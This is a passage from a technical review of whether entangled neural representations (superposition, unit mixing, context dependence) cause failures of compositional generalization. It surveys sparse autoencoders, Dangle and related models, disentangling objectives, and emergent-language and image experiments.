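A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, so polysemanticity is another term for unit mixing. One common explanation is superposition. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a network represents concepts as directions, and it can represent more concepts than it has units by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Each unit must then contribute to many concepts.

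Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example in which two units represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. The readout for each feature is the dot product of the state with that feature's direction, with negative values set to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readout recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If all three are active, at strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the readout returns (0.3, 0, 0), and the second and third features are lost.

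Superposition is an additive code, so it has no interaction between features, but its errors depend on which features are active together. This could matter for new combinations, because a readout that works despite the overlaps in its training data may fail on an overlap that did not occur there.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) proves that classifiers with enough units can avoid the problem when the correct answers depend on the underlying factors in a simple log-linear way. If there are at least as many units as factor dimensions that matter for the answer, the best possible network stores those dimensions linearly, though its individual units may still mix them, as in Code 1. With fewer units, the best network generally has to store the factors nonlinearly. The theorems concern networks that perform perfectly on their training distribution, so they don't determine what happens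 on combinations outside it.

### Sparse autoencoders and their limits

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo superposition without being told which concepts to look for. It approximates a hidden state x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n

where b is a constant vector, the d's are learned directions and the f's are activations that cannot be negative. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty on the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. The dictionary usually has many more directions than the hidden state has units.

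Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active over 10 million tokens.

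Cui and colleagues prove that sparse autoencoders have a problem beyond the difficulties of training. Under their model of superposition, the autoencoders generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse, meaning that hardly any are active at once. The features of a sentence with several words and relations may well not be sparse enough.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes another problem, feature absorption. A feature for words beginning with S might respond to 95% of them but not the rest, because more specific features respond to those instead. Swapping the general feature would then work for some words and fail for others, even if the model treats them all alike.

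*SAEBench* includes a version of the RAVEL test that trains a mask to choose which features to swap. With this version, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports a Disentangle score of 0.706 and a Cause score of 0.676 for a widely used sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, which implies an Iso score of about 0.74. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports an average of 0.717 for one type of sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. These scores are well above the 48.6% from 2024, but the model and the way of choosing features both changed, so it is unclear how much the autoencoders themselves improved.

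The training method in *C²R* (2026) reduced two known faults in autoencoders, feature absorption and the splitting of one concept across several features, but left the RAVEL score about the same. Chanin found that the Disentangle score varied very little when the test was repeated on the same autoencoder, but he could not check whether the score tracks the true features, because that would require a real language model whose features are already known.

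*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) avoids approximation errors by splitting the neurons themselves. Suppose a neuron computes 2a + 3b, where a is active for dogs and b for violins. DUNE replaces it with two subunits, 2a and 3b, which always add up to the original value. To find the split, it collects the inputs that activate the neuron most and calculates how much each unit in the previous layer contributed. It then groups inputs with similar contributions and divides the neuron's incoming weights among the groups. The groups share any weights that don't clearly belong to one of them.

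In DINOv2, an image model, DUNE raised the similarity score of each unit's top images from 36 to 65, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Six of the seven sparse autoencoders in the comparison reduced accuracy by 1.4 to 6.7 percentage points. DUNE can make unit mixing easier to inspect and lets researchers adjust one concept at a time. But an exact split leaves every output unchanged, including any errors on new combinations, so the split by itself cannot make a model generalize better.

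### Separate features with overlapping effects

RAVEL's attributes are facts about a single entity. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined factors of whole sentences, which are closer to the elements recombined in tests of compositional generalization. They generated 382,459 training sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

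The features looked well disentangled by the DCI measures. Most predicted only one concept, and simple classifiers could recover every concept almost perfectly. Completeness was the weak point, because capturing everything the classifiers could learn about one concept generally took about ten features.

The researchers then steered the models by setting the feature that best matched a concept to five times its highest normal activation. They measured how the evidence for every concept changed at the final layer. Selectivity is the size of the change in the intended concept divided by the total change in the others. Good decoding scores did not predict high selectivity, which averaged 0.25–0.31 with standard sparse autoencoders. At a selectivity of 0.29, the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect, though they are spread over several concepts. The best average for any type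 of autoencoder was 0.84.

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The two matched almost exactly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00, so the features barely interacted even though their effects overlapped.

This pattern is less worrying for compositional generalization than the word "entanglement" suggests. Code 1, which handles the unseen combination correctly, shows the same pattern. Raising its first unit shifts the readouts of both A and B, and raising both units produces the sum of the shifts from raising each one alone. The steering results would look much the same if the models had additive codes and the autoencoders had picked directions slightly misaligned with the concepts.

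There are three reasons to be cautious about that reading. Steering at five times the normal maximum, unlike an interchange intervention, puts the model in states it never reaches by itself. R² can also be near 1 even when there are interactions, if they are small compared with the main effects. Finally, when the model is given a sentence that combines two factors, its encoding of the sentence might contain an interaction that adding two features to a hidden state never triggers.

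### From swap scores to new combinations

A swap score depends on the method as well as the model, so it only indirectly limits how entangled the model can be. On the same model and data, the RAVEL score ranged from about 40 to 66 depending on the method, so a low score may only mean that the method did a poor job of finding the parts to swap. A high score is more informative because it shows that at least that much separation is possible, provided the search didn't create the effect.

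None of these studies compares a model's swap score with its accuracy on combinations missing from its training data. RAVEL in its current form could not provide that comparison, because it generally keeps only facts the model already gets right. Its tests on new entities and new prompts use data withheld from the search method, but the model may have seen all of that data in training.

*COGS* keeps "hedgehog" out of object position in training, so it would allow a direct test. A researcher could use sentences with other nouns to find the feature that carries a noun's identity, then copy that feature from "A hedgehog ate the cake" into the object of "The baby liked the boy". If the decoder wrote that the baby liked the hedgehog, the readout could handle the new combination. If the same model failed on "The baby liked the hedgehog", the error would probably arise earlier, when the encoder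 builds the hidden state for "hedgehog" in an unfamiliar position. If the swap failed, the fault could lie in the readout or in the search for the feature. Running the test on many copies of a model, each trained from a different random start, would show whether copies with higher swap scores also make fewer errors on new sentences.

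## Changing the model so that it entangles less

If entangled representations cause errors on new combinations, a model that entangles less should make fewer of these errors. Since 2019, several groups have built models based on this idea, usually by changing the architecture. Accuracy on new combinations often rises, sometimes by a lot. But a new architecture changes several things at once, so the improvement may not come from less entanglement.

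### Separate vectors for meaning and order

The first models of this kind were designed for Lake and Baroni's "jump" test, in which a network learns "jump" only as a one-word command and must then carry out commands like "jump twice". In a standard recurrent network with attention, the encoder's hidden states both determine which input word the decoder attends to and supply the content it translates. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics*, used a separate set of vectors for each function.

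A word's content vector comes from a learned matrix applied to that word alone, so the rest of the sentence cannot affect it. The second vector comes from a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. To choose output i, the decoder uses the second set of vectors to compute an attention weight αᵢⱼ for each word j, and then averages the content vectors mⱼ with those weights:

dᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ mⱼ

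A linear layer picks the action using only dᵢ. For "jump twice", the weights should select "jump" for two steps in a row, and the layer outputs the action for "jump" each time. The content vector of "jump" is the same as when "jump" is the whole command, so context dependence is zero by design in this half of the model.

Over 25 runs, the network averaged 78.4% on the "jump" test, with a median of 91.0%. Most runs were nearly perfect, but a few failed badly. The best earlier recurrent network had scored 12.5%, though a convolutional network without such separation had reached 69.2%.

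Two variants help to explain the result. In one, a recurrent network also produced the content vectors, so they depended on context, and accuracy fell to 42.3%. The best comparison is with the original model's mean of 78.4%, although Russin and colleagues compare the 42.3% with the median. In the other, the output layer could use both sets of vectors, and accuracy stayed high at 88.7%. So the network needed a context-free vector for each word, but the two streams did not have to be fully separate.

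Li, Zhao and colleagues (2019) started from a similar design in *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions*, with two learned vectors per word. The "function" vectors feed a recurrent network that produces the attention weights, and the "primitive" vectors supply the content. But they noticed that splitting the vectors does not force the network to use them differently. The function vectors for "jump" and "run" could still differ, and then what the network learned about "run twice" would not carry over to "jump twice".

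To limit how much information the vectors could carry, they added random noise to both sets of vectors during training and penalized the vectors' size. With noise, two vectors have to be far apart for the network to distinguish them reliably, and the penalty discourages large distances. The network therefore tends to keep only distinctions that improve its predictions. "Run" and "look" behave identically in every command, so giving them different function vectors would not improve predictions.

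Accuracy on the "jump" test rose to 98.8%. The table gives the averages over five runs when Li and colleagues took the design apart.

| Version of the model | Accuracy on "jump" |
|---|---|
| Full model | 98.8% |
| Noise and penalty on function vectors only | 79.8% |
| Decoder also sees its previous output | 68.8% |
| One vector per word, with noise and penalty | 63.4% |
| Noise and penalty on primitive vectors only | 29.5% |
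| Two vectors per word, no noise or penalty | 14.1% |

The bottom row is the most informative for the entanglement hypothesis. Two separate vectors without any pressure to discard information scored about the same as the best earlier network in their comparison (14.0%), while a single vector with that pressure averaged 63.4%. Runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points for the single-vector model, but a divided architecture isn't enough by itself. Russin and colleagues' network worked without the penalty, perhaps because they trained it with dropout, which also adds noise by randomly switching off units.

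*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives a proof for an algorithm of this type. Suppose the network gets all its training examples right, each attention map falls on a single word, and the entropies of the syntactic and semantic representations are as low as possible. Then all the action words have the same syntactic vector, and the network generalizes correctly on the "jump" test. The proof uses pairs of training commands, such as "look twice" and "run twice", that share a template and differ in one word.

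Li and colleagues also tried a small translation task in which the invented word "daxy" appeared in only one sentence pattern during training. Accuracy on other patterns rose from 12.5% to 62.5%, which sounds more impressive than it is, since there were eight test sentences. (The remaining three translations differed from the reference but were also correct.)

The approach does not help with every kind of generalization. On commands that needed longer outputs than any in training, the two models scored 15.2% and 20.3%, no better than ordinary networks. On the hard splits of CFQ, a dataset of questions paired with database queries, a comparison by Lin and colleagues lists Li and colleagues' model at 7.1% and a plain Transformer at 17.9%. A likely reason is that each action in the "jump" task translates one input word, while a symbol in a database query can depend on how several words relate,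 which a vector that ignores context does not encode.

### Dangle, step by step

Dangle, the model that Zheng and Lapata built in 2021, keeps contextual vectors but computes new ones for every output symbol. The output written so far takes the place of the markers in the toy experiment. To produce symbol t of the output, Dangle does the following:

1. Join the source sentence to the output so far and add a placeholder, giving [x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, placeholder].
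2. Run a Transformer encoder over the joined sequence. Attention lets the source words draw on the output so far, so their hidden states differ from those at the previous step.
3. Predict yₜ from the new hidden states.
4. Add yₜ to the output and start again.

For "the cake on the table in a house", a standard encoder produces a single vector for "table", which the decoder uses for two clauses, one placing the cake on the table and one placing the table in the house. After generating the first clause, Dangle can compute a new vector for "table" that mostly encodes information about the house.

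The model has two variants, which differ in the third step. The encoder-only variant uses a small network to predict the symbol from the placeholder's hidden state. The encoder-decoder variant passes the re-encoded source and the output so far to a standard decoder. Zheng and Lapata used the first for semantic parsing and the second for translation, where the first did poorly.

Dangle's training objective does not reward disentanglement. Zheng and Lapata admit that it may seem odd to disentangle a representation by giving the encoder more information. They expect simplicity bias to make the encoder ignore information that isn't needed to predict the next symbol, but this assumption has only weak support.

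Re-encoding is also slow. For a source of n tokens and an output of m tokens, the running time of a standard Transformer grows as n² + m², because every token attends to every other token in its own sequence. Dangle repeats this work for each output token, so its running time grows as m(n² + m²). An output of 60 tokens therefore takes roughly 60 times as much work as it would with a standard Transformer.

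### What Dangle gained

On *COGS*, Zheng and Lapata tested Dangle with two ways of representing word order. Absolute positions give each token a vector for its place in the sequence, and relative positions represent the distance between two tokens. The table shows accuracy on sentences with deeper nesting than in training.

| Model | "That" clauses | Prepositional phrases | All of *COGS* |
|---|---|---|---|
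| Transformer, absolute positions | 3.4% | 8.9% | 85.5% |
| Dangle, absolute positions | 11.4% | 5.7% | 85.9% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Dangle, relative positions | 13.8% | 13.5% | 85.4% |
| T5, pretrained | 12.5% | 18.0% | 85.9% |
| Dangle on RoBERTa, pretrained | 24.6% | 34.7% | 87.6% |

With relative positions, Dangle scores about 14% on both kinds of nesting, where the plain Transformer scores 0, but such a weak baseline overstates the benefit. Compared with the better of the two plain Transformers, Dangle gains 10.4 points on clauses and 4.6 on prepositional phrases. With absolute positions, Dangle did worse than the plain model on prepositional phrases. If re-encoding always reduced a harmful entanglement, its benefit should not depend this much on how the model represents position.

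The two pretrained models aren't directly comparable either, because T5 and RoBERTa differ in architecture and pretraining. Zheng and Lapata chose T5 as the baseline because they had found that a pretrained decoder mattered on *COGS*, and RoBERTa has no decoder. They also tuned the models' settings on a sample of the generalization set, which probably inflated all the scores somewhat.

The evidence is stronger when training includes deeper sentences. Zheng and Lapata moved examples from the test set to the training set, one depth at a time, and tested on the remaining examples. These are the results with relative positions.

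| Deepest nesting in training | Clauses: Transformer | Clauses: Dangle | Phrases: Transformer | Phrases: Dangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0% | 13.8% | 0.0% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 0.0% | 18.2% | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 24.7% | 2.5% | 31.9% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 27.2% | 4.6% | 44.3% |

The plain Transformer gained almost nothing from the extra examples, and switching it to absolute positions didn't help. Zheng and Lapata suggest that Dangle benefits because many nouns in the original data never occur at depth 2, so a model can wrongly treat the noun as a clue to depth, and seeing nouns at more depths removes that clue. This explanation involves coverage as well as encoding, and only Dangle could exploit the better coverage.

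The gain was larger on CFQ. A model with RoBERTa as its encoder averaged 43.4% on the three hard splits, and Dangle raised the average to 66.1%, with most of the improvement on the second and third splits. Dangle's average is close to the 67.3% of a system built specifically for this dataset.

However, the baseline's small decoder had no pretraining, so part of Dangle's gain could come from predicting the output with a pretrained network. This is probably not the whole explanation, because a version of T5 with 11 billion parameters has a pretrained decoder and averaged only 42.1%, even though its developers had simplified the queries to match the questions more closely.

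The third test was CoGnition, the English-to-Chinese benchmark with newly assembled phrases. With relative positions, Dangle mistranslated the new phrase in 22.8% of sentences, compared with 30.5% for a Transformer of similar size. The share of phrases mistranslated in at least one of their five contexts fell from 63.8% to 50.6%. With absolute positions the improvement was smaller, from 29.4% to 24.4% of sentences.

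Zheng and Lapata give the example "behind the small doctor on the floor", whose parts are common in the training data but whose combination is very rare. The Transformer produced Chinese for "the small doctor behind the floor" or "the small doctor on the floor", or dropped some of the words, while Dangle translated the phrase correctly in all five contexts. The first error looks like what the hypothesis predicts, since the model attached "behind" to the wrong noun. A single example doesn't show how common such errors are.

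### R-Dangle

Dangle required too much computation for tasks with long outputs. In SMCalFlow-CS, the set of calendar requests, the programs average about 100 symbols and the longest has 411. Zheng and Lapata made two changes to Dangle in 2022 and called the result R-Dangle.

The first change was to re-encode the source only at intervals. With an interval of 6, the model does this before generating the first, seventh and thirteenth symbols, and so on. In between, it behaves like an ordinary Transformer and reuses the latest encodings. Zheng and Lapata argue that this should be enough because Transformers already translate most phrases well, so entanglement can't be a problem at every step.

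The second change was that R-Dangle computes the values once, from the source alone, and recomputes only the keys. The keys determine where the decoder attends in the source, and the values are the information it receives from those positions. The 2019 models also kept content stable while letting attention vary, but R-Dangle's values still depend on the rest of the source sentence.

For the new experiments, Zheng and Lapata also retrained the plain Transformer and Dangle with 12 encoder layers and 12 decoder layers. The table shows errors on CoGnition from both papers.

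| Model | Sentences with an error in the new phrase | Phrases with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2021 | 30.5% | 63.8% |
| Dangle, 2021 | 22.8% | 50.6% |
| Transformer, retrained | 23.4% | 53.7% |
| Dangle, retrained | 19.7% | 47.0% |
| R-Dangle | 16.0% | 42.1% |

Retraining the Transformer with better settings and more layers reduced its errors by 7.1 points without any re-encoding, nearly as much as the 7.7 points Dangle had gained in 2021. Under equal conditions, Dangle's advantage over the Transformer shrinks to 3.7 points. R-Dangle increases it to 7.4 points with the same number of parameters as the models it is compared with.

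The differences are small on ReaCT, the German-to-English test built from natural text. The Transformer scored 11.4, Dangle 11.8 and R-Dangle 12.3 in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. All three scored 36.0 or 36.1 on ordinary test sentences. Zheng and Lapata also compared R-Dangle with the Transformer on the full pool of 1.3 million candidate sentences. The two did about equally well on most of them, but R-Dangle's lead grew as sentences consisted of more and shorter familiar pieces. A model that was better at translation in general would presumably lead on the easier sentences too, so this is some of the best evidence that re-encoding helps with recombination in particular.

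Frequent re-encoding worked best for translation. On CoGnition, R-Dangle's BLEU score fell from 63.4 when it re-encoded at every step to 62.1 when it re-encoded every eight steps, just above the Transformer's 61.9.

The results on SMCalFlow-CS were different. With an interval of 6, R-Dangle built on the pretrained model BART raised accuracy from 47.2% to 50.6% when training included 16 examples of combined skills, and from 61.9% to 64.1% with 32. With an interval of 40 and 16 examples, it still reached 50.3%, even though an average program of 100 symbols then gets only three encodings. It kept most of the gain with so few encodings, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each prediction needs its own.

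Other methods gained more on this dataset. With 16 real training examples, generating extra ones raised T5 from 44.7% to 61.4%, about five times R-Dangle's improvement. That method broadens the coverage of the training data without changing the architecture.

Zheng and Lapata tried the reverse of R-Dangle's design, with shared keys and refreshed values, and found that it generalized significantly worse. They concluded that entanglement is more likely to occur in shared keys. But they inferred their conclusion from the generalization scores, which entanglement is supposed to explain, and did not measure entanglement in R-Dangle itself.

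### Drawing on lower layers

Lin and colleagues, who developed a model called CompoSition, argue that syntax and word meaning are entangled in the encoder's top layer, which is normally the only layer the decoder reads. They trained small networks to predict parts of speech and semantic tags from each layer of a translation encoder. The lower layers were better for parts of speech and the upper layers for semantic tags.

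CompoSition gives the decoder access to every layer. Each encoder layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network, so six layers have twelve outputs. For each decoder layer, the model learns one weighted sum of the twelve outputs to use for keys and another to use for values:

keys = Σᵢ wᵢ Hᵢ  values = Σᵢ uᵢ Hᵢ

With six decoder layers, this takes 12 sums of 12 terms each, or 144 weights if each weight is a single number. That is negligible in a model with 35 million parameters.

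On CoGnition, sentence-level errors fell from 28.4% to 20.4%, and on CFQ average accuracy rose from 43.4% to 59.4%. When all the keys and values shared one weighted sum, errors on CoGnition were 22.6%, so most of the benefit came from mixing layers at all. When the model could mix only the top three layers, errors were 27.0%, hardly better than the baseline, so the lower layers were evidently important.

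Some of the same researchers proposed a related model in *Layer-wise Representation Fusion for Compositional Generalization* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023). In a Transformer, each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and they argue that this simple addition lets information from distant layers fade. They gave every layer of the encoder and decoder an extra attention step over the outputs of all the layers below it. The error rate on CoGnition fell to 20.0%, and accuracy on CFQ rose to 52.4%.

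The extra attention raised the number of parameters from 35 to 48 million, so Zheng and colleagues tested whether size explained the gain. A deeper plain Transformer with 46 million parameters had an error rate of 25.7%, so size could account for about 2.7 points of the 8.4-point improvement. A small version of their model, with 33 million parameters, had an error rate of only 21.1%. Adding the extra step to the encoder alone gave an error rate of 21.2%, and adding it to the decoder alone gave 25.8%.

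Neither paper measured entanglement. Lin and colleagues showed what different layers encode, and that their model learned different weights for different keys and values. Zheng and colleagues plotted which layers the extra attention drew on. These results show that the models use several layers, but they would look the same if nothing were entangled and the upper layers had simply lost information that the decoder needed.

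The mechanism fits the diagnosis poorly, because adding a vector rich in syntax to one rich in meaning does not keep the two apart and could well increase unit mixing. The decoder may gain more direct access to the lower layers, where a word's vector has absorbed less of the rest of the sentence. If so, these models work for much the same reason as Russin and colleagues' content vectors, and the relevant kind of entanglement would be context dependence.

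### A disentangling objective for questions about images

To disentangle representations, all the models so far rely on their architecture or on a general pressure against storing information. Du, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disentanglement-Based Equivariant Learning for Compositional VQA*, trained their model, DEAL, directly for disentanglement. DEAL answers questions about pictures by choosing from a fixed list of answers, so it isn't a sequence-to-sequence model, but its components are Transformers.

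DEAL represents each word and each property of an object in the picture with a vector of its own. The disentangling part of its training goes as follows:

1. Encode the input into vectors z₁, …, z_N, and train a decoder to reconstruct the input from them.
2. Keep one vector, zᵢ, and replace all the others with vectors from other examples.
3. Decode this mixture and encode the result again.
4. Penalize the squared distance between the new zᵢ and the original.

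The penalty is small only if the vector for one concept stays nearly the same when the other concepts change, which is close to a definition of low context dependence. A second objective swaps some of an example's vectors for those of another example and requires the model's internal output to move a matching amount towards the other example's output. This trains the model on combinations that never occur in the data.

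Du and colleagues used two tests. In CLEVR-CoGenT, cubes and cylinders swap colours between training and test, so a model that has seen yellow cubes must recognize a yellow cylinder. The questions in GQA-SGL are about photographs and combine familiar ways of asking and referring.

| Training objectives | CLEVR-CoGenT | GQA-SGL |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 84.3% | 54.6% |
| Answers and disentangling | 85.2% | 56.0% |
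| Answers and swapping | 87.1% | 59.1% |
| All three | 88.2% | 61.4% |

Disentangling by itself added 0.9 and 1.4 points, and training on swapped vectors added 2.8 and 4.5. The gains from disentangling are about the size of the variation between runs, and the 1.4 points on GQA-SGL amount to about three of its 200 new questions. Disentangling helped slightly more when combined with swapping. The larger effect came from swapping, which shows the model new combinations and so again fills gaps in the training data.

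Du and colleagues measured entanglement by repeating the replacement procedure on 1,000 pictures and 1,000 questions and recording how far the retained vector moved. For most examples, it moved less in the model trained with the penalty. This is to be expected, since the penalty reduced that same quantity. The measure is also a raw distance, which can fall just because all the vectors have become smaller.

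Both models in the measurement learned to reconstruct their inputs, and only one had the penalty for movement. In the table, however, "disentangling" includes both reconstruction and the penalty, so it is unclear how much of the 0.9 or 1.4 points came from the reduction in movement.

### Did less entanglement cause the gains?

For the hypothesis to hold, the change to the model must reduce entanglement, and that reduction must improve accuracy on new combinations. Higher accuracy supports both claims only if the change could not have improved accuracy in some other way, but all of these changes could have.

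| Model | Another possible source of the gain | Did the researchers measure entanglement? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate streams (Russin and colleagues) | Attention that suits word-by-word translation | No, though one stream ignores context by design |
| Separate vectors with noise (Li and colleagues) | General benefits of regularization | No |
| Dangle | More computation, earlier use of the output so far, pretrained output side on CFQ | Yes, just before the output layer |
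| R-Dangle | More computation, earlier use of the output so far | No |
| CompoSition | Direct access to lower layers | No |
| Layer-wise fusion | Direct access to lower layers, more parameters | No |
| DEAL | Training on new combinations | Yes, with the quantity it trained on |

Dangle comes closest to providing evidence for both links, because it had a lower variance ratio and higher accuracy than the Transformer. But the lower ratio may be a result of better predictions, and the ratio does not cover the source encodings.

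Extra computation is probably not the main reason for Dangle's gains. Zheng and Lapata gave the plain Transformer the same eight encoder and four decoder layers that Dangle had on CoGnition, and it did no better than with six of each. R-Dangle also scores higher when it computes the values only once than when it refreshes them along with the keys, even though it does less re-encoding. Neither comparison matches total computation, though, because a deeper Transformer still encodes the source only once.

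The output so far is harder to rule out as an explanation. An ordinary decoder has this information too, but Dangle combines it with the source much earlier and processes the two together through several layers. This could help the model keep track of which parts of the sentence it has already handled. Losing track would be especially harmful in deeply nested sentences, where most of the failures that Kim and Linzen saw were outputs that stopped too early. Better tracking would also explain why R-Dangle benefits from new keys but not from new values, since the keys determine where the decoder attends next. If this explanation is right, the source encodings could still be as entangled as before.

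A control for this is easy to add to Dangle's encoder-decoder variant. The encoder would still run at every step, but it would receive the same number of placeholders instead of the output so far, which would keep the amount of computation unchanged. The decoder would still receive the real output. If the gain remained, it could not come from the content of the output. If the gain disappeared, the encoder must need that content, either to track which source words have been translated or to separate factors. To distinguish these two explanations, the researcher could give the encoder only marks on the source words already translated. If the marks restored the gain, tracking would be enough to explain it.

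A decisive test has to change entanglement while the architecture, the amount of computation and the information available to each part stay the same. One way is to train a standard Transformer with an extra penalty on the interaction between two factors. For factor values a and b, let v(a, b) be the average hidden state for that combination. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate contribution of each factor:

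I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(a, ·) − v(·, b) + v(·, ·)

where a dot means an average over all values of that factor. The penalty would be the mean squared length of I, divided by the total variance so that the network could not reduce it by shrinking its vectors. Reversing the sign of the penalty would produce a deliberately more entangled network.

The penalty needs some complete sets of four combinations in the training data, because an additive code can always fit any three of the four. *COGS* has enough of these sets among its ordinary nouns and verbs. The researcher would then check that the interaction had also fallen for the held-out combinations and that accuracy on familiar sentences had not changed.

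Because noise and a size penalty alone made a large difference for Li and colleagues, the experiment also needs a control group with an equally strong penalty computed from shuffled factor labels. If accuracy on new combinations rose with the real penalty, fell with the reversed one and did not change with the shuffled one, that would be strong evidence that entanglement causes errors.

Among the models here, DEAL's second row comes closest to this, since it adds an objective without changing how the model answers questions. For translation, the closest is a 2023 training method by Yongjing Yin and colleagues that rewards a Transformer for representing the same word consistently across sentences and for making consistent predictions. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut errors on CoGnition from 28.4% to 20.2%, about as much as CompoSition did, with only 25 million parameters. This is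 encouraging for the hypothesis because the network needs no new parts. But the method rewards both kinds of consistency at once, so we can't tell from the error rate which one helped.

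## Checking whether disentangled representations recombine

Another way to test the hypothesis is to measure how disentangled a network's representations are, or to give the network separate factors as input, and then test whether it handles new combinations. Most of these tests use pictures or small artificial codes, where the researcher knows the factors exactly.

A disentangled model that fails to recombine would show that disentanglement is not sufficient for recombination. Zheng and Lapata's explanation could still be right if the model failed for some other reason, because they call entanglement only one cause of failure. An entangled model that recombines would show that disentanglement is not necessary. This is a bigger problem for their explanation, because it means that at least that model's kind of entanglement does no harm.

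### Networks that invent a code

An early result favours the hypothesis. In 2016, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues tested a recurrent network that holds lists of words in short-term memory. Some lists contained words the network had never seen. *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network recalled these lists only when it had learned highly selective units, each responding to a particular letter. This selectivity is the opposite of unit mixing. The result doesn't establish that selectivity caused the recall, since the same training conditions could have produced both.

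*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov et al., 2020) reached a different conclusion using two recurrent networks that play a communication game. The sender receives an object with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values, and writes a message of three to eight symbols. The receiver must name the value of every attribute from the message alone. The networks are trained on 90% of the possible combinations and tested on the other 10%. The message serves the same function as the encoder's hidden states in a sequence-to-sequence model, but it consists of discrete symbols.

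The main measure was positional disentanglement, which adapts the mutual information gap to messages. For each position, it compares the two attributes about which the symbol is most informative. Its average over positions is 1 if every position encodes a single attribute. Chaabouni and colleagues also used a version that ignores symbol order, and a third measure of whether similar objects get similar messages.

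At least one of the three measures correlated significantly with accuracy on new combinations (p < 0.01) in only 4 of 141 settings. This is weaker evidence against a link than it looks, because most settings had at most ten usable runs, and with ten runs a correlation has to be nearly 0.8 to be significant at that level. The results from one setting with many successful runs are more convincing. Codes there that gave more than 98% accuracy on new combinations had positional disentanglement scores from 0.02 to 0.72, so this kind of disentanglement is clearly not necessary for high accuracy on new combinations.

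Disentanglement may be close to sufficient for generalizing to new combinations. Of the codes that scored above 0.5, 90% gave more than 80% accuracy on new combinations. But those codes came from different settings, and the number of possible objects had a large effect by itself. Accuracy rose steadily with that number (a rank correlation of 0.86), even when the number of training examples stayed the same.

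One code with over 99% accuracy, which used three symbols for two attributes, shows how a partly entangled code can work. Chaabouni and colleagues replaced the symbols in some positions with symbols from other messages and recorded how often the receiver still got each attribute right.

| Positions left intact | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | 1% | 68% |
| 3 | 89% | 1% |
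| 2 and 3 | 89% | 69% |
| 1 and 2 | 1% | 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% | 3% |

Position 3 mostly encodes the first attribute and position 2 the second. The symbol in position 1 is uninformative on its own, but it resolves cases that the other two leave ambiguous. Its meaning depends on context, but the receiver still decodes it correctly in new combinations.

Disentangled codes had an advantage when Chaabouni and colleagues froze a successful sender and trained a new receiver to decode its messages. With a receiver of the original design, positional disentanglement correlated at 0.87 with how fast the receiver learned and at 0.80 with its accuracy on new combinations. With a simple feed-forward receiver, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.50. An encoder and decoder that train together resemble the original sender and receiver, since each can adapt to the other. A classifier fitted to frozen hidden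 states is more like the new receiver. Disentanglement may therefore help such classifiers more than it helps the model itself.

Chaabouni and colleagues used lists of attributes as inputs, so the factors were already separate. *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations* (2023) used pictures instead and again found no simple correlation between disentanglement, message structure and success on new combinations. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, reached a similar conclusion with codes they designed by hand.

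### Disentangled models of pictures

The picture experiments mostly use autoencoders, which have an encoder that compresses a picture into a few numbers and a decoder that redraws the picture from them. A variational autoencoder also adds noise to these numbers and penalizes the information they carry. A stronger penalty often makes each number track one factor.

Montero and colleagues trained six such models on pictures of simple shapes that varied in shape, size, rotation and position. In the easiest test, the training set lacked one of 243 blocks of combinations, which contained small ellipses in one corner at certain angles. In a harder test, the training set had no squares in the right half of the picture, although it had other shapes there. Every model could redraw the missing ellipses, but none could redraw a square on the right, no matter how disentangled the model's representation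 was.

The models failed in different ways. The more entangled ones drew a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there, such as an ellipse. Montero and colleagues think the success with ellipses came from similarity to the training pictures, since the missing block had close neighbours on every side.

Montero and colleagues also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of every factor. This input was fully disentangled, but the decoder still failed to draw the squares left out of training. The result is the clearest evidence that disentanglement is not sufficient for recombination, because there was no encoder to mix the factors. The researchers suggest that models also need a way to bind factors while keeping them independent.

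Redrawing a picture may give a model no reason to learn how factors combine, so Montero and colleagues tried a task that requires it, in which the model has to copy one property of a second picture onto the first. The models learned the task, but when the training set lacked a whole range of combinations, reconstruction error rose from 50 on familiar pictures to 346 on new ones. When only one small block of combinations was missing, the error did not rise.

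### Where the failure happens

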